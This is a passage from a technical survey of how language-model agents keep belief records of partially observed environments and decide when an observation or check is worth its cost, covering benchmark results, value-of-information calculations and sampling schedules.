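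Singh and colleagues first showed the belief model examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, then trained both models together by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. They rewarded both models for winning text adventure games. They also rewarded the belief model for adding new facts, dropping contradicted ones, matching the game's true state and using the full range of labels.

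Progression of States needs no training. The agent's own language model proposes an update after each step. A second call to the same model, the Belief Sentinel, checks for entries that contradict each other or the observations. If an update put the mug on the countertop, the Sentinel should flag the conflict with step 1, and the agent could correct the entry before adopting it.

LAMB updates its record without writing any text:

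1. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the result that actually followed the agent's action. LAMB takes the logarithm and subtracts the average over all hypotheses, which gives each hypothesis a score.
2. A neural network adjusts the shared evidence and the hypotheses, using these scores.
3. The network calculates new weights for the hypotheses.
4. It converts the record into 12 tokens and places them before the current observation.

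With only two hypotheses, the handle would score "sink" at ln 0.8 − (ln 0.8 + ln 0.2)/2 = 0.69 and "drawer" at −0.69. Ding and colleagues trained the network, along with a small add-on to the language model Qwen3-8B, on recorded runs. It learned to imitate an expert's actions and to predict their results and the simulator's true state.

In the Belief-State Engine, ordinary software runs the Bayes filter and the language model only chooses actions. At every step, the model receives a new prompt containing only a fixed description of the task and the current probabilities. In the example, the prompt would not mention that a handle had been visible.

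Separate claims, such as those in Agent-BRACE, can't express that the mug is in only one place. If "the mug is in the sink" has a probability of 0.8 and "the mug is in the drawer" has 0.2, treating the two as independent gives a 16 percent chance that both are true and a 16 percent chance that neither is. A language model may take into account that there is only one mug, but the record doesn't enforce this constraint. The Bayes filter avoids the problem because each of its states describes the whole situation. LAMB can avoid it too, as long as each hypothesis places the mug in one location.

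### Belief trapping

An agent can keep an accurate record and still get nowhere. Suppose the drawer is stuck, so the agent pulls at it, goes back to look at the sink, and then pulls at the drawer again. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping, which means continuing to act without meaningful progress towards the goal. Progression of States detects it from the last eight steps:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

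P is the share of items unresolved at the start of the eight steps that stay unresolved throughout. The software calculates it separately for things to learn and things to achieve, and uses the larger value. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record repeats an earlier version. If the mug's location stays unknown, P is 1. If six of the eight steps also bring no progress, S is 0.75, and with an R of 0.5, health is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is just low enough to trigger a recovery. A hard problem doesn't trigger a recovery by itself, because health stays at 1 while every step brings progress and nothing repeats.

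The recovery adds two instructions to the agent's prompt. The first depends on whether the record is not changing, repeating in a cycle or changing in ways that don't help. The second depends on whether the agent still has to learn something or achieve something. In the search for the mug, the agent would have to break its cycle and look for evidence that distinguishes the sink from the drawer, so it might reach into the water.

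In a real run, Kimi-K3 had to find out why a shop's inventory service was slow. It could not tell whether the service was waiting for a database or busy with its own processing, and it kept searching logs that could not show which. At step 22, the software instructed it to find evidence that would distinguish the two. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor usage, and it submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27. The processor data alone did not prove the diagnosis, but they let the agent move past the question it had been stuck on.

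### Do agents do better with a record than with their history?

Luo and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering household chores (ALFWorld), office and data tasks (LOCA-Bench), faults in software systems (RCA-100) and medical cases (ClinDiag). Each cell gives the success rate, as a percentage, using the full history, Progression of States without its consistency check, and the complete system.

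| | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 / 73.9 / 88.8 | 81.3 / 91.8 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 94.8 / 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 / 44.6 / 56.4 | 69.7 / 67.4 / 74.3 | 62.9 / 62.7 / 70.9 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 / 31.1 / 38.8 | 36.9 / 48.5 / 51.5 | 32.0 / 47.6 / 49.5 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 / 44.5 / 45.0 | 49.2 / 54.5 / 54.8 | 46.9 / 51.5 / 52.2 |

The complete system beat the full history in all 12 comparisons. It also beat four other ways of managing the history, including compression and summaries organised by subgoal. On LOCA-Bench, an unchecked record did about as well as the full history or slightly worse, so the benefit there depended on the check. The check made little difference on ClinDiag, where the agent gathers facts about a patient instead of changing anything. Removing the recovery from trapping lowered performance by 2.7 to 15.7 percentage points.

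A good record doesn't help if the model can't act on it. The complete system finished only 36 to 41 percent of the LOCA-Bench tasks that required the agent to operate on the environment, such as updating a stock of materials. In many of the wrong diagnoses on ClinDiag, the agent had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

Agent-BRACE won 72.8 percent of its text games with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. Models of the same sizes trained with reinforcement learning to act from their full history won 58.3 and 74.0 percent. All of the models trained on one type of game and played that type and two others. In the cooking games, which least resembled the training games, the larger model did better with its full history (75.5 percent) than with Agent-BRACE (69.0 percent). On ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE succeeded in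 30.7 percent of tasks and the full-history model in 27.9 percent.

LAMB completed 92.5 percent of 200 ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, while the same Qwen3-8B model, tuned to use its full history, completed 62.5 percent. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, the figures were 83.5 and 40.5 percent. PABU, an existing system that keeps a text summary of the agent's progress, scored 86.5 percent on ALFWorld and 61.5 percent on ScienceWorld.

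Most of LAMB's advantage over the full history on ALFWorld seems to come from something other than its memory. When Ding and colleagues trained a version whose acting model received no belief record, it completed 80.0 percent of the tasks. The complete record added 12.5 points. A badly organised record was much worse than none, since a version with 12 memory tokens but no division into shared evidence and hypotheses completed only 46.5 percent.

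Agent-BRACE's performance also depended on the quality of its belief model. When Singh and colleagues kept the belief model fixed and trained only the acting model, the average success rate fell to 51.3 percent with the smaller model and 56.7 percent with the larger, both below the full-history models. With only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", the success rates were 68.3 and 65.3 percent, respectively. The finer labels helped, especially with the larger model, but training the belief model mattered more.

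To save money, Chattopadhayay and Halder compared their engine with only two of six planned baselines. In one, GPT-4o received only the latest observation. In the other, it kept its own belief in free text. They did not test an agent that reads its full history. In the tiger problem, both baselines opened a door without listening and chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. With exact probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40. A later run of the same system was correct in only 21 of 25 games, so its advantage may be smaller than in the main result.

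In a larger task, the agent had to break into six simulated computers, each either vulnerable or secure. The average scores were −2.8 for the engine, 7.9 for the free-text belief and −5.4 for the model that saw only the latest observation, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the three methods.

Without the correction step, the engine succeeded in only 1 of 25 tiger games, because its belief stayed at fifty-fifty and the agent usually kept listening until time ran out. Removing the prediction step did no measurable harm, but neither task could have revealed any, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens and the simulated computers never changed. The researchers planned but did not run a test that gave the model its recent history along with the probabilities. Their evidence therefore supports using exact probabilities in one small problem, but not the claim that hiding the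 history helps.

### The cost in tokens

A short record doesn't always reduce an agent's token use, because updating and checking the record also take tokens. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, Progression of States used 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the full-history agent's 356,000. Choosing actions took 21 percent fewer tokens than the full-history agent used, but writing the record took 697,000 and the Sentinel's checks took 822,000. A fairer comparison would give the full-history agent the same number of tokens, perhaps by letting it diagnose each case five times and submit the most common answer.

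LAMB uses few input tokens because it never writes its record as text. It used about 4,000 per ALFWorld task, compared with 297,000 for an untrained Qwen3-8B with its full history, partly because LAMB finished in 14 steps instead of 41. Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. AgentEvol, a trained agent that rereads its history, used almost five times as many input tokens as LAMB but took 12 seconds per task, compared with LAMB's 19.

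In Agent-BRACE, the acting model's input length stayed almost constant for 100 steps while the full history kept growing. But Agent-BRACE calls two models at every step, and it needed about five more steps per game than the full-history models. The Belief-State Engine used 1,270 tokens per tiger game, compared with 459 for the model that saw only the latest observation, mainly because the Belief-State Engine listened before acting.

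### Wrong labels and missing facts

A certainty label is useful only if it matches how often claims with that label are true. Singh and colleagues checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent.

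Some of this is due to the scoring, which treated "unknown" as a probability of zero. Early on, claims with that label were true 68 percent of the time, so scoring them as zero gave an average error of 0.68. Scoring them as 50 percent would have reduced it to 0.25. The labels at the top of the scale were much more reliable, with "confirmed" claims true at least 95 percent of the time and "almost certain" claims at least 91 percent. The agent was too cautious overall, which may waste steps but is usually safer than acting on a false certainty.

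A compressed record can also drop a fact that the agent needs later. Ding and colleagues tested this by replaying runs in which an agent visited a place and then took eight unrelated actions. The test was to pick the original observation from four candidates using only the memory. The answer was right in all 24 cases with the full history or LAMB's record, but in only 33 percent with PABU's text summary. Accuracy with the summary was only 42 percent even immediately after the observation, so most of the loss occurred when PABU first wrote the fact down. PABU still completed most ALFWorld tasks, which suggests that the agent seldom needed the missing details.

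An agent that reads both a ledger of the current state and its interaction history can still find facts that the ledger omits, but it has to read more than it would with the ledger alone. The business agent in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works this way.

### Where the probabilities come from

An exact Bayesian module needs a model of the environment, including every possible state and the chance of each observation. In the search for the mug, somebody had to supply the 20 percent chance of seeing a handle when the mug isn't in the sink. If the true figure is 60 percent because people in this house often leave pans to soak, the probability that the mug is in the sink should be 0.57, but the module would still give 0.80.

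The mug may also be somewhere that isn't on the list, such as the dishwasher. If so, once the agent has searched all four listed places, every probability is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Chattopadhayay and Halder's software records this event for a person to review, since it means the model of the environment is wrong. They also describe ways to learn the model from data or to keep probabilities over several models, but tested neither.

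The number of states can also become too large. Six computers that are each vulnerable or secure have 64 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. In its general form, the prediction step compares every state with every other, or about a trillion pairs for twenty computers. Larger problems would need an approximation such as a particle filter.

The trained systems need less knowledge when they run, but they rely on a simulator during training. LAMB learns from labels of the true state, and Agent-BRACE earns rewards for matching it. Few offices could supply such labels for their own software. Without the labels, LAMB's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.5 to 86.5 percent. Without its two rewards for accurate updates, Agent-BRACE's average fell from 79.3 to 75.3 percent, although its score in the cooking games rose from 69 to 82.

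### Do stronger models need a record?

A model that can track the state from a long history should gain less from a separate record. These studies gave records only to models weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

On ALFWorld, Progression of States added fewer points for models that scored higher with full history: 26 for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13 for Kimi-K3 and 4 for GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 already succeeded in 93 percent of tasks with full history, so it had little room to improve. The share of failures that the system removed fell less, from 70 percent to 68 and 56. On RCA-100, where no model was close to the maximum score, the gains were 15, 15 and 17 points, so there was no sign that the stronger models benefited less from the record.

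Gemini 3 Flash, with its full history and no special training, completed 97.5 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5 percent for LAMB. LAMB did better on ScienceWorld, by 83.5 percent to 72.5, and in the survival game Crafter, where it unlocked 58.6 percent of the achievements, compared with Gemini's 51 percent. A more capable model can therefore make up for the lack of a belief record in some environments, but the effect of LAMB's memory is hard to isolate because LAMB was trained on these tasks.

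Long contexts have not removed the need for explicit belief records. Luo and colleagues lengthened the descriptions of the environment in LOCA-Bench from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most methods did worse as the text grew, but Progression of States stayed roughly level from 96,000 tokens onwards. At 256,000 tokens, it was 11 to 16 points ahead of the best alternative, depending on the model.

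## What one more observation is worth

An agent with a good belief record knows roughly how likely each stored fact is to be wrong. To decide whether to check a fact, it also has to consider how bad a mistake would be and whether the result of the check could change what it does. Someone who is going to take an umbrella anyway gains nothing from a weather forecast, even if they are very unsure whether it will rain.

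The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. The standard reference is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). An agent should look if this value exceeds what it gives up to look.

### A single stored fact

Suppose a shop's agent has stored a customer's address and has to send them a parcel. It can post the parcel to that address or leave it at a depot for the customer to collect. Let q be the probability that the address is stale. Posting to a stale address costs L more than using the depot. If the address is still right, posting is worth G more than using the depot.

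Posting therefore has an expected loss of qL, and using the depot has an expected loss of (1 − q)G. Without a check, the agent chooses the smaller of the two. With a perfect check, it posts if the address is right and uses the depot if it isn't, so it avoids both losses. The check is worth the loss it removes:

value of a perfect check = min(qL, (1 − q)G)

Suppose L is 100, G is 20 and a phone call to check costs 2. The call is worth making if 100q and 20 × (1 − q) are both above 2, so q must be between 0.02 and 0.9. The call is worth most when the two losses are equal, at q = 1/6.

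If an address has a 1 percent chance of failing each day and never becomes right again, q rises with time as follows:

| Days since last confirmed (approximate) | q | Loss from posting | Loss from using the depot | Value of the call | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 19.8 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 19.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 18 | 1/6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
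| 229 | 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 298 | 0.95 | 95 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The call becomes worth making after about two days. Before that, the agent would post the parcel anyway, and the call would almost certainly confirm the address. After 229 days, the agent would use the depot anyway, and the call would seldom change that decision. The call is worth more at q = 1/6 than at q = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about the address, because a wrong posting costs five times as much as a needless trip to the depot.

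The upper limit exists only because the call reveals whether the old address is still correct and nothing else. If the customer also gives the new address, the agent can post the parcel there, and the call is worth 20 at any q above 1/6. Re-reading a database usually works like this, since it returns the current value. If a fact can become true again, q may also never reach the upper limit, as with the warehouse item whose q levelled off at 0.25.

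This calculation assumes the fact is used once. If five parcels are going to the same customer today, one call protects all of them, so L and G are five times as large. The call is then worth making at a q of 0.004, only about ten hours after the last confirmation.

The calculation also assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the agent consults a directory that is right 90 percent of the time. At q = 0.02, the directory is worthless even if it is free, because a report that the customer has moved raises q only to 0.155. That is still below 1/6, so the agent would post the parcel anyway. At a price of 2, the directory is worth consulting only if q is between 0.043 and 0.57.

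An agent also observes by asking the user questions, which takes the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate what the user might want and how the user would answer each possible question. The agent asked a question only if the expected gain exceeded a set penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. One alternative had the agent keep asking until its confidence passed a threshold, but no single threshold suits every task. In their guessing games, correctly identifying an animal was worth 1 and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10, so the same level of doubt justified more questions about the patient.

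The method depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this in testing by turning each task into an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

### When looking is one of the agent's actions

An observation can also improve decisions after the next one, which the formula for a single use leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) studies a type of POMDP in which the agent chooses at every step what to do and whether to observe the state, which carries a penalty. If it observes, it sees the whole state without error. Otherwise it sees nothing and has to rely on the prediction step. Deciding whether to order a blood test in intensive care is a similar choice, as is deciding when a phone app should use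 sensors that drain the battery.

An agent that sees its reward may be able to work out the state without observing it directly. In *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022), the agent still receives its reward when it doesn't observe the state, but it can't see how much.

Nam and colleagues proposed a two-stage method. The agent first observes at every step, with a penalty each time, until it has learned how the environment behaves. It then uses a general POMDP planner to decide when to observe. The planner can find very good plans, but it takes too much computation for large problems.

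Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, made the problem easier with a simplifying assumption. When the agent chooses what to do, it assumes that it will know the true state from the next step onwards, at no cost. This lets it ignore future uncertainty while it compares actions. Only then does it decide whether to pay for an observation, using what they call the measuring value:

measuring value = expected gain from choosing the next action with knowledge of the state − cost of the observation

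In their example, the agent will be in one state with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2, and each state has a different action that earns 1. Without looking, the agent chooses the action for the more likely state and earns 0.8 on average. If it looks, it earns 1 minus the penalty for looking, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty is at most 0.2. The single-fact formula gives the same threshold with q = 0.2 and L = G = 1.

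Later decisions can change that limit. In one of their test environments, an agent that finds itself in the bad state can return to the start and try again. An agent that always looks will eventually earn 1, but it needs 1.25 observations on average. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if 1.25 times the penalty per observation is at most 0.2, which lowers the limit to 0.16.

Krale and colleagues also tested the method on a small frozen lake with holes in the ice, where each move had a 50 percent chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and each look subtracted 0.05. Two versions of their method averaged 0.75 and 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the two-stage method and 0.41 for an older method that learned never to look. On a more slippery lake, where the agent often slid sideways, every method earned almost no reward.

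The assumption fails when one action leaves the agent needing to look and another doesn't. Suppose a path on the left leads to a prize of 100. A path on the right leads to two doors, one of which hides a prize of 101, and it costs 10 to find out which. The agent goes right because it assumes it will know the correct door for free, but it has to pay 10 and ends up with 91 instead of 100. Krale and colleagues proved that the total loss from this kind of mistake cannot exceed the cost of looking at every step, so the method is fairly safe when observations cost little.

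### The same memory, different actions

In the single-fact formula, q describes the memory, while L and G depend on what the agent is about to do. Suppose an agent's stored bank details for a supplier have a 5 percent chance of being out of date, delaying a task costs 20, and a check costs 2. If the agent is putting the details in a draft email that a colleague will review, a mistake may cost only 5, so the check is worth 0.25 and the agent should skip it. If the agent is about to send a payment, a mistake may cost 1,000, so the check is worth 19 and the agent should do it before paying.

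*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach action-conditioned verification. It points out that a system scoring only the memory, for example by its age or source, will treat the draft and the payment alike.

They also warn against scoring a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the planned action, because on average it doesn't lower it at all. If the parcel's address has a 1/6 chance of being stale, posting has an expected loss of 16.7. After a perfect check, posting has an expected loss of 100 with probability 1/6 and zero otherwise, which still averages 16.7. The gain comes entirely from the chance to use the depot instead, which this score leaves out, so a program that used it would never make a check.

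Higher stakes don't always make an imperfect check more useful. Suppose a fact has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, declining to act costs 20 whether or not the fact is right, and a check costs 2 and is right 90 percent of the time. The best choice depends on the cost of acting on a wrong fact:

- Below about 62, the agent should act without checking.
- Between 62 and 1,440, it should check first.
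- Above 1,440, it should decline without checking.

A check that confirms the fact still leaves a 1.2 percent chance that it is wrong. If a mistake would mean a loss of 2,000, the expected loss from acting is then about 24, so the agent should decline whatever the check shows. If the check were perfect but otherwise the same, it would remain worthwhile however high the stakes.

Wang and colleagues built these calculations into a program, AMV-Guard, that examines each action before it runs. The program identifies the facts the action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and makes the most valuable check. It then recalculates and decides whether to check again, let the action run, or decline it. The table compares AMV-Guard with three alternatives in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with messages, contacts and settings.

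| Method | Average cost of checks | Tasks where it allowed a harmful action | Tasks where it allowed any action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 66.7% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 1.84 | 0% | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Checking everything still allowed many harmful actions because it did not account for the risk that remained after the checks. Some checks were unreliable, and some facts could not be checked. The researchers deliberately made stored facts wrong in most of the tasks, so these rates of harm are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

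On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, a simpler version of AMV-Guard spent 21 percent less on checks than the method that chose them in advance. It allowed harmful actions in 7.9 percent of tasks, compared with 18.9 percent for an agent that always acted. It also completed fewer tasks, 28.0 percent compared with the agent's 35.5 percent.

In another test, the researchers kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of the high-loss cases. When the possible loss was high, it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64.2 percent of cases. When the possible loss was medium, both versions allowed them in 64.2 percent of cases. The result therefore depends heavily on the losses an engineer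 enters.

A program that looks only one check ahead can also stop too early. Suppose an agent will act only if it is at least 90 percent sure that two facts are both right, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. Confirming one fact raises the joint probability from 64 to 80 percent, which isn't enough, so neither check seems worth making alone. Confirming both would let the agent act. Considering pairs of checks raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard allowed from 17 to 100 percent under its final settings.

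### When free information hurts

If an observation takes no time or other resources, it seems that an agent can never lose by making it. The agent can ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway, so its best plan with the observation is at least as good as its best plan without it. This theorem, usually credited to David Blackwell (1953) and Howard, applies to a single decision-maker. It assumes that nobody else reacts, that looking changes neither the world nor the available actions, and that the agent interprets the observation correctly. The last assumption failed when the Ingenuity helicopter used pictures with the wrong timestamps.

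The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that traders can be worse off if everyone learns an outcome before they trade. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, but not which. Each harvest is worth 100. They can agree in advance to share what survives, which guarantees each of them 50. If a forecast first reveals which field will flood, the farmer with the safe field will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer still expects 50 on average, but can no longer insure against ending up with nothing.

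Observing can also change the thing the agent is trying to learn about. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Each day, the app can send a suggestion, and it can also send a survey about the user's commitment to being active. The answers help it decide when suggestions will work, but frequent surveys make users less engaged, which weakens later suggestions. The researchers split the value of a survey into an immediate gain from better decisions, which is never negative, and a delayed effect, which can be negative.

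In simulations based on 42 real users, sending a survey every day worked best when surveys did no harm. When surveys did a little harm and suggestions worked noticeably better for committed users, an algorithm that learned when to send surveys worked best. When commitment made little difference to whether a suggestion worked, never sending surveys was better.

A software agent's actions can have consequences even when it only reads. If an assistant opens a user's email and the program marks it as read, the user may never notice the message. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models take such effects into account, using short stories about time travel. The agent may read records and then go back once to change the past. Under one rule, reading only gives information, while under the other, anything the agent has read stays true, so reading can rule out the change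 it needs to make.

In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head delivered to the right gate, but there is only a 30 percent chance that the head is on the van. The agent can travel back to before the van left and load the head itself. It should read a notice that names the gate. It should not read a photo, taken after the van left, that shows whether the head is still in the hall. If the agent sees the head there, it can no longer go back and load it, so reading the photo lowers the chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

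Zhang tested five models on 30 stories with such a trap, 12 times each. Two further versions of the prompt included a reminder that reading a record can make some changes impossible. One version gave the reminder once, in the rule, and the other gave it under every record. An agent making the best possible choices would have succeeded in 91 percent of the runs in which reading had consequences.

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read the trap when reading had consequences | With one reminder | With a reminder under every record | Success when reading had consequences, no reminder |
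|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 27% | 6% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but failed to apply it before reading. After reading a trap that ruled out the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it in about two-fifths of these cases, usually while saying that it would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that travelling at once had a 60 percent chance of success. It also recognised that it would fail if the record showed the wrong thing, which was 70 percent likely. It read the record anyway, without comparing the two options.

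In the stories that also contained a record they needed, these three models read it in at least 95 percent of runs, so the reminder under every record did not make them avoid reading altogether. Because the reminder was the same under harmless records and traps, the models had to infer which ones to avoid.

The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet read the trap in 77 percent of runs, up from 56, while Luna's rate fell from 39 to 25 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 both drafted and checked the stories, and no other people have yet tested whether they are clear. Real tools seldom state the consequences of reading as plainly as these rules did.

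Zhang suggests that developers could put a reminder in the description of each tool whose use has consequences, instead of one general warning in the agent's instructions. The study did not test this, and an earlier benchmark of tool use found that similar hints in tool descriptions had no measurable effect.

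## Scheduling observations over time and across many facts

Periodic sampling means observing at fixed intervals, as when a nurse checks on a patient every two hours. In event-triggered sampling, an event prompts the observation, as when the nurse waits at the desk until a monitor sounds an alarm. A nurse with twenty patients must also decide how to divide the rounds among them.

An agent with many stored facts has to decide both when to check each fact and which facts to check. If it can't make every check that would be individually worthwhile, it has to weigh the checks against one another and against the work they interrupt.

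### Fixed intervals and triggers

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two methods on a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down unpredictably and has no tendency to return. A controller resets the quantity to zero at each sample. The same calculation applies to an agent's estimate of a random walk if each observation is exact, because each observation then resets the agent's error to zero.

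We can choose units so that the variance of the walk grows by 1 per hour. The agent's expected squared error t hours after a look is then t. If the agent looks every h hours, this error rises steadily from 0 to h between looks, so its average is h/2.

Now suppose the agent looks whenever its error reaches a distance d in either direction. The expected squared error still grows by 1 per hour until the agent looks, when the squared error is exactly d². The average wait is therefore d² hours.

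The error starts each cycle at zero and never passes d. Over a long period, its probability density forms a triangle, highest at zero and falling in a straight line to nothing at d and −d:

density of error x = (d − |x|) / d²

Averaging x² over this triangle gives d²/6. If both methods observe equally often, h equals d², so the mean squared error is h/2 with fixed intervals and h/6, a third as large, with the trigger.

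For example, suppose an exchange rate wanders with a variance of 1 square cent per hour. An agent that looks every four hours has a mean squared error of 2 square cents, or a typical error of 1.4 cents. A trigger that fires when the rate has moved 2 cents since the last update also fires every four hours on average, but the typical error is 0.8 cents. An agent on a fixed schedule would have to look every 80 minutes to match that.

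The trigger does better because the rate moves unevenly. Sometimes it barely changes for ten hours, and scheduled observations achieve little. Sometimes it moves 2 cents within an hour, and a schedule would leave the error uncorrected.

Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but it compares the trigger with a conventional controller that applies a constant push between samples, so part of the difference comes from how each one corrects errors. They found that the trigger's advantage increases when samples are far apart and errors grow on their own, as in the laboratory's count of bacteria.

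### An agent that has to pay to look

A trigger on the true state requires continuous monitoring, which works if monitoring takes few resources and only the response takes many. Examples are the bedside monitor and NightWatch, whose small model monitors the screen while the main agent reasons. Software can approximate a trigger by taking very frequent readings and acting only when one passes the limit. This reduces the number of actions but not the number of readings, so it doesn't help an agent that needs to limit its readings.

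Such an agent can trigger only on its own uncertainty. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (Trimpe, 2016) describes a self-trigger, which sets the time of the next update when the current one happens. The software predicts how much an update would reduce the expected squared error at each later step, and chooses the first step at which the reduction is large enough to justify the update. Trimpe uses this rule to schedule when a sensor sends its estimate to a distant computer, but an agent can also use it to schedule its observations.

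For the random walk, the expected squared error depends only on the time since the last observation. The self-trigger therefore gives the same interval every time, and the threefold advantage disappears.

A self-trigger helps when uncertainty grows at a rate that varies in ways the agent can predict. Suppose the variance of the exchange rate grows by 1 per hour while the market is open, from 08:00 to 17:00, and by 0.1 per hour overnight. Looking is worthwhile once the variance reaches 4. If the agent last looked at 16:00, the variance is 1 when the market closes, 2.5 when it opens again and 4 at 09:30, when the agent looks again. On a fixed four-hour schedule, the agent would have looked four times in that period.

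### The age of information

Engineers who study networks often measure how current a receiver's information is by its age. In *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) define the age of information as the time since the source generated the newest update that has arrived. A report written at nine that arrives at eleven is two hours old on arrival.

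If an agent chooses when to sample a random walk without seeing it, its expected squared error equals the age, in the units used above, so the best it can do is keep the average age low. If the sampler can see the walk, Sun and colleagues proved that it should wait until the value has changed by a set amount. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023) reports numerical tests showing that this can cut the average squared error to less than half that of the best age-based schedule.

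When answers take time to arrive, asking as often as possible may not give the lowest average age. Suppose an agent can have only one query open at a time. Half of the answers arrive immediately and half take two hours, and each describes the state at the moment of the query. If the agent asks again as soon as each answer arrives, the average age is 2 hours. If it waits half an hour after each immediate answer, the average falls to 1.85 hours. A query straight after an immediate answer would add almost no new information and might block further queries for two hours.

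### Many facts under one budget

A web crawler revisits web pages to keep a search engine's copies up to date. It can't visit every page all the time, so it needs a rule for dividing its visits among them. Cho and Garcia-Molina studied this problem in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), assuming that each page changes at random times but at a constant average rate λ.

At a time t after a visit, the copy is still correct with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval between two visits gives the page's freshness, the share of time for which the copy is correct:

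F = (1 − e^(−r)) / r

Here r is the average number of changes between visits. If a page changes as often as the crawler visits, r is 1 and the copy is correct 63 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent, the crawler must visit more than twice as often as the page changes. These figures are for evenly spaced visits. If the crawler visits at random times instead, freshness at r = 1 falls to 50 percent.

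Visiting pages in proportion to how often they change may not be the best schedule. Suppose one page changes nine times a day on average and another changes once a day.

| Visits per day (fast page + slow page) | Freshness of fast page | Freshness of slow page | Mean freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 + 0.2, in proportion to changes | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 1 + 1, evenly | 0.111 | 0.632 | 0.372 |
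| 0 + 2, all to the slow page | 0 | 0.787 | 0.393 |
| 9 + 1, in proportion to changes | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 5 + 5, evenly | 0.464 | 0.906 | 0.685 |
| 7 + 3 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.707 |

With two visits a day, the crawler does best to ignore the fast page. A new copy of that page stays correct for 2 hours and 40 minutes on average, compared with a day for the slow page, so a visit to the slow page usually adds more time with a correct copy. But each extra visit to the same page helps less, because the copy is more likely to be correct already. With ten visits a day, the fast page should get most of them, though a smaller share than its share of the changes.

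Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that dividing visits evenly among pages beats dividing them in proportion to how often each page changes, whenever the pages change at different rates. The best allocation is usually different from both. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five visits in total, it is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits respectively.

They also checked their assumption about random changes by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. The intervals between changes fitted the assumption well, although daily visits can't reveal the pattern of pages that change several times a day.

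### Importance and the cost of being wrong

Freshness gives every page equal weight and doesn't distinguish a copy that went out of date an hour ago from one that went out of date last year. The crawler can instead minimise the average time since its copies went out of date, counting a correct copy as zero. Ignoring a page then raises the average a lot, because its copy gets further out of date every day. The best allocation for the same five pages becomes 0.84, 0.97, 1.03, 1.07 and 1.09 visits, so the page that changes fastest now gets the most.

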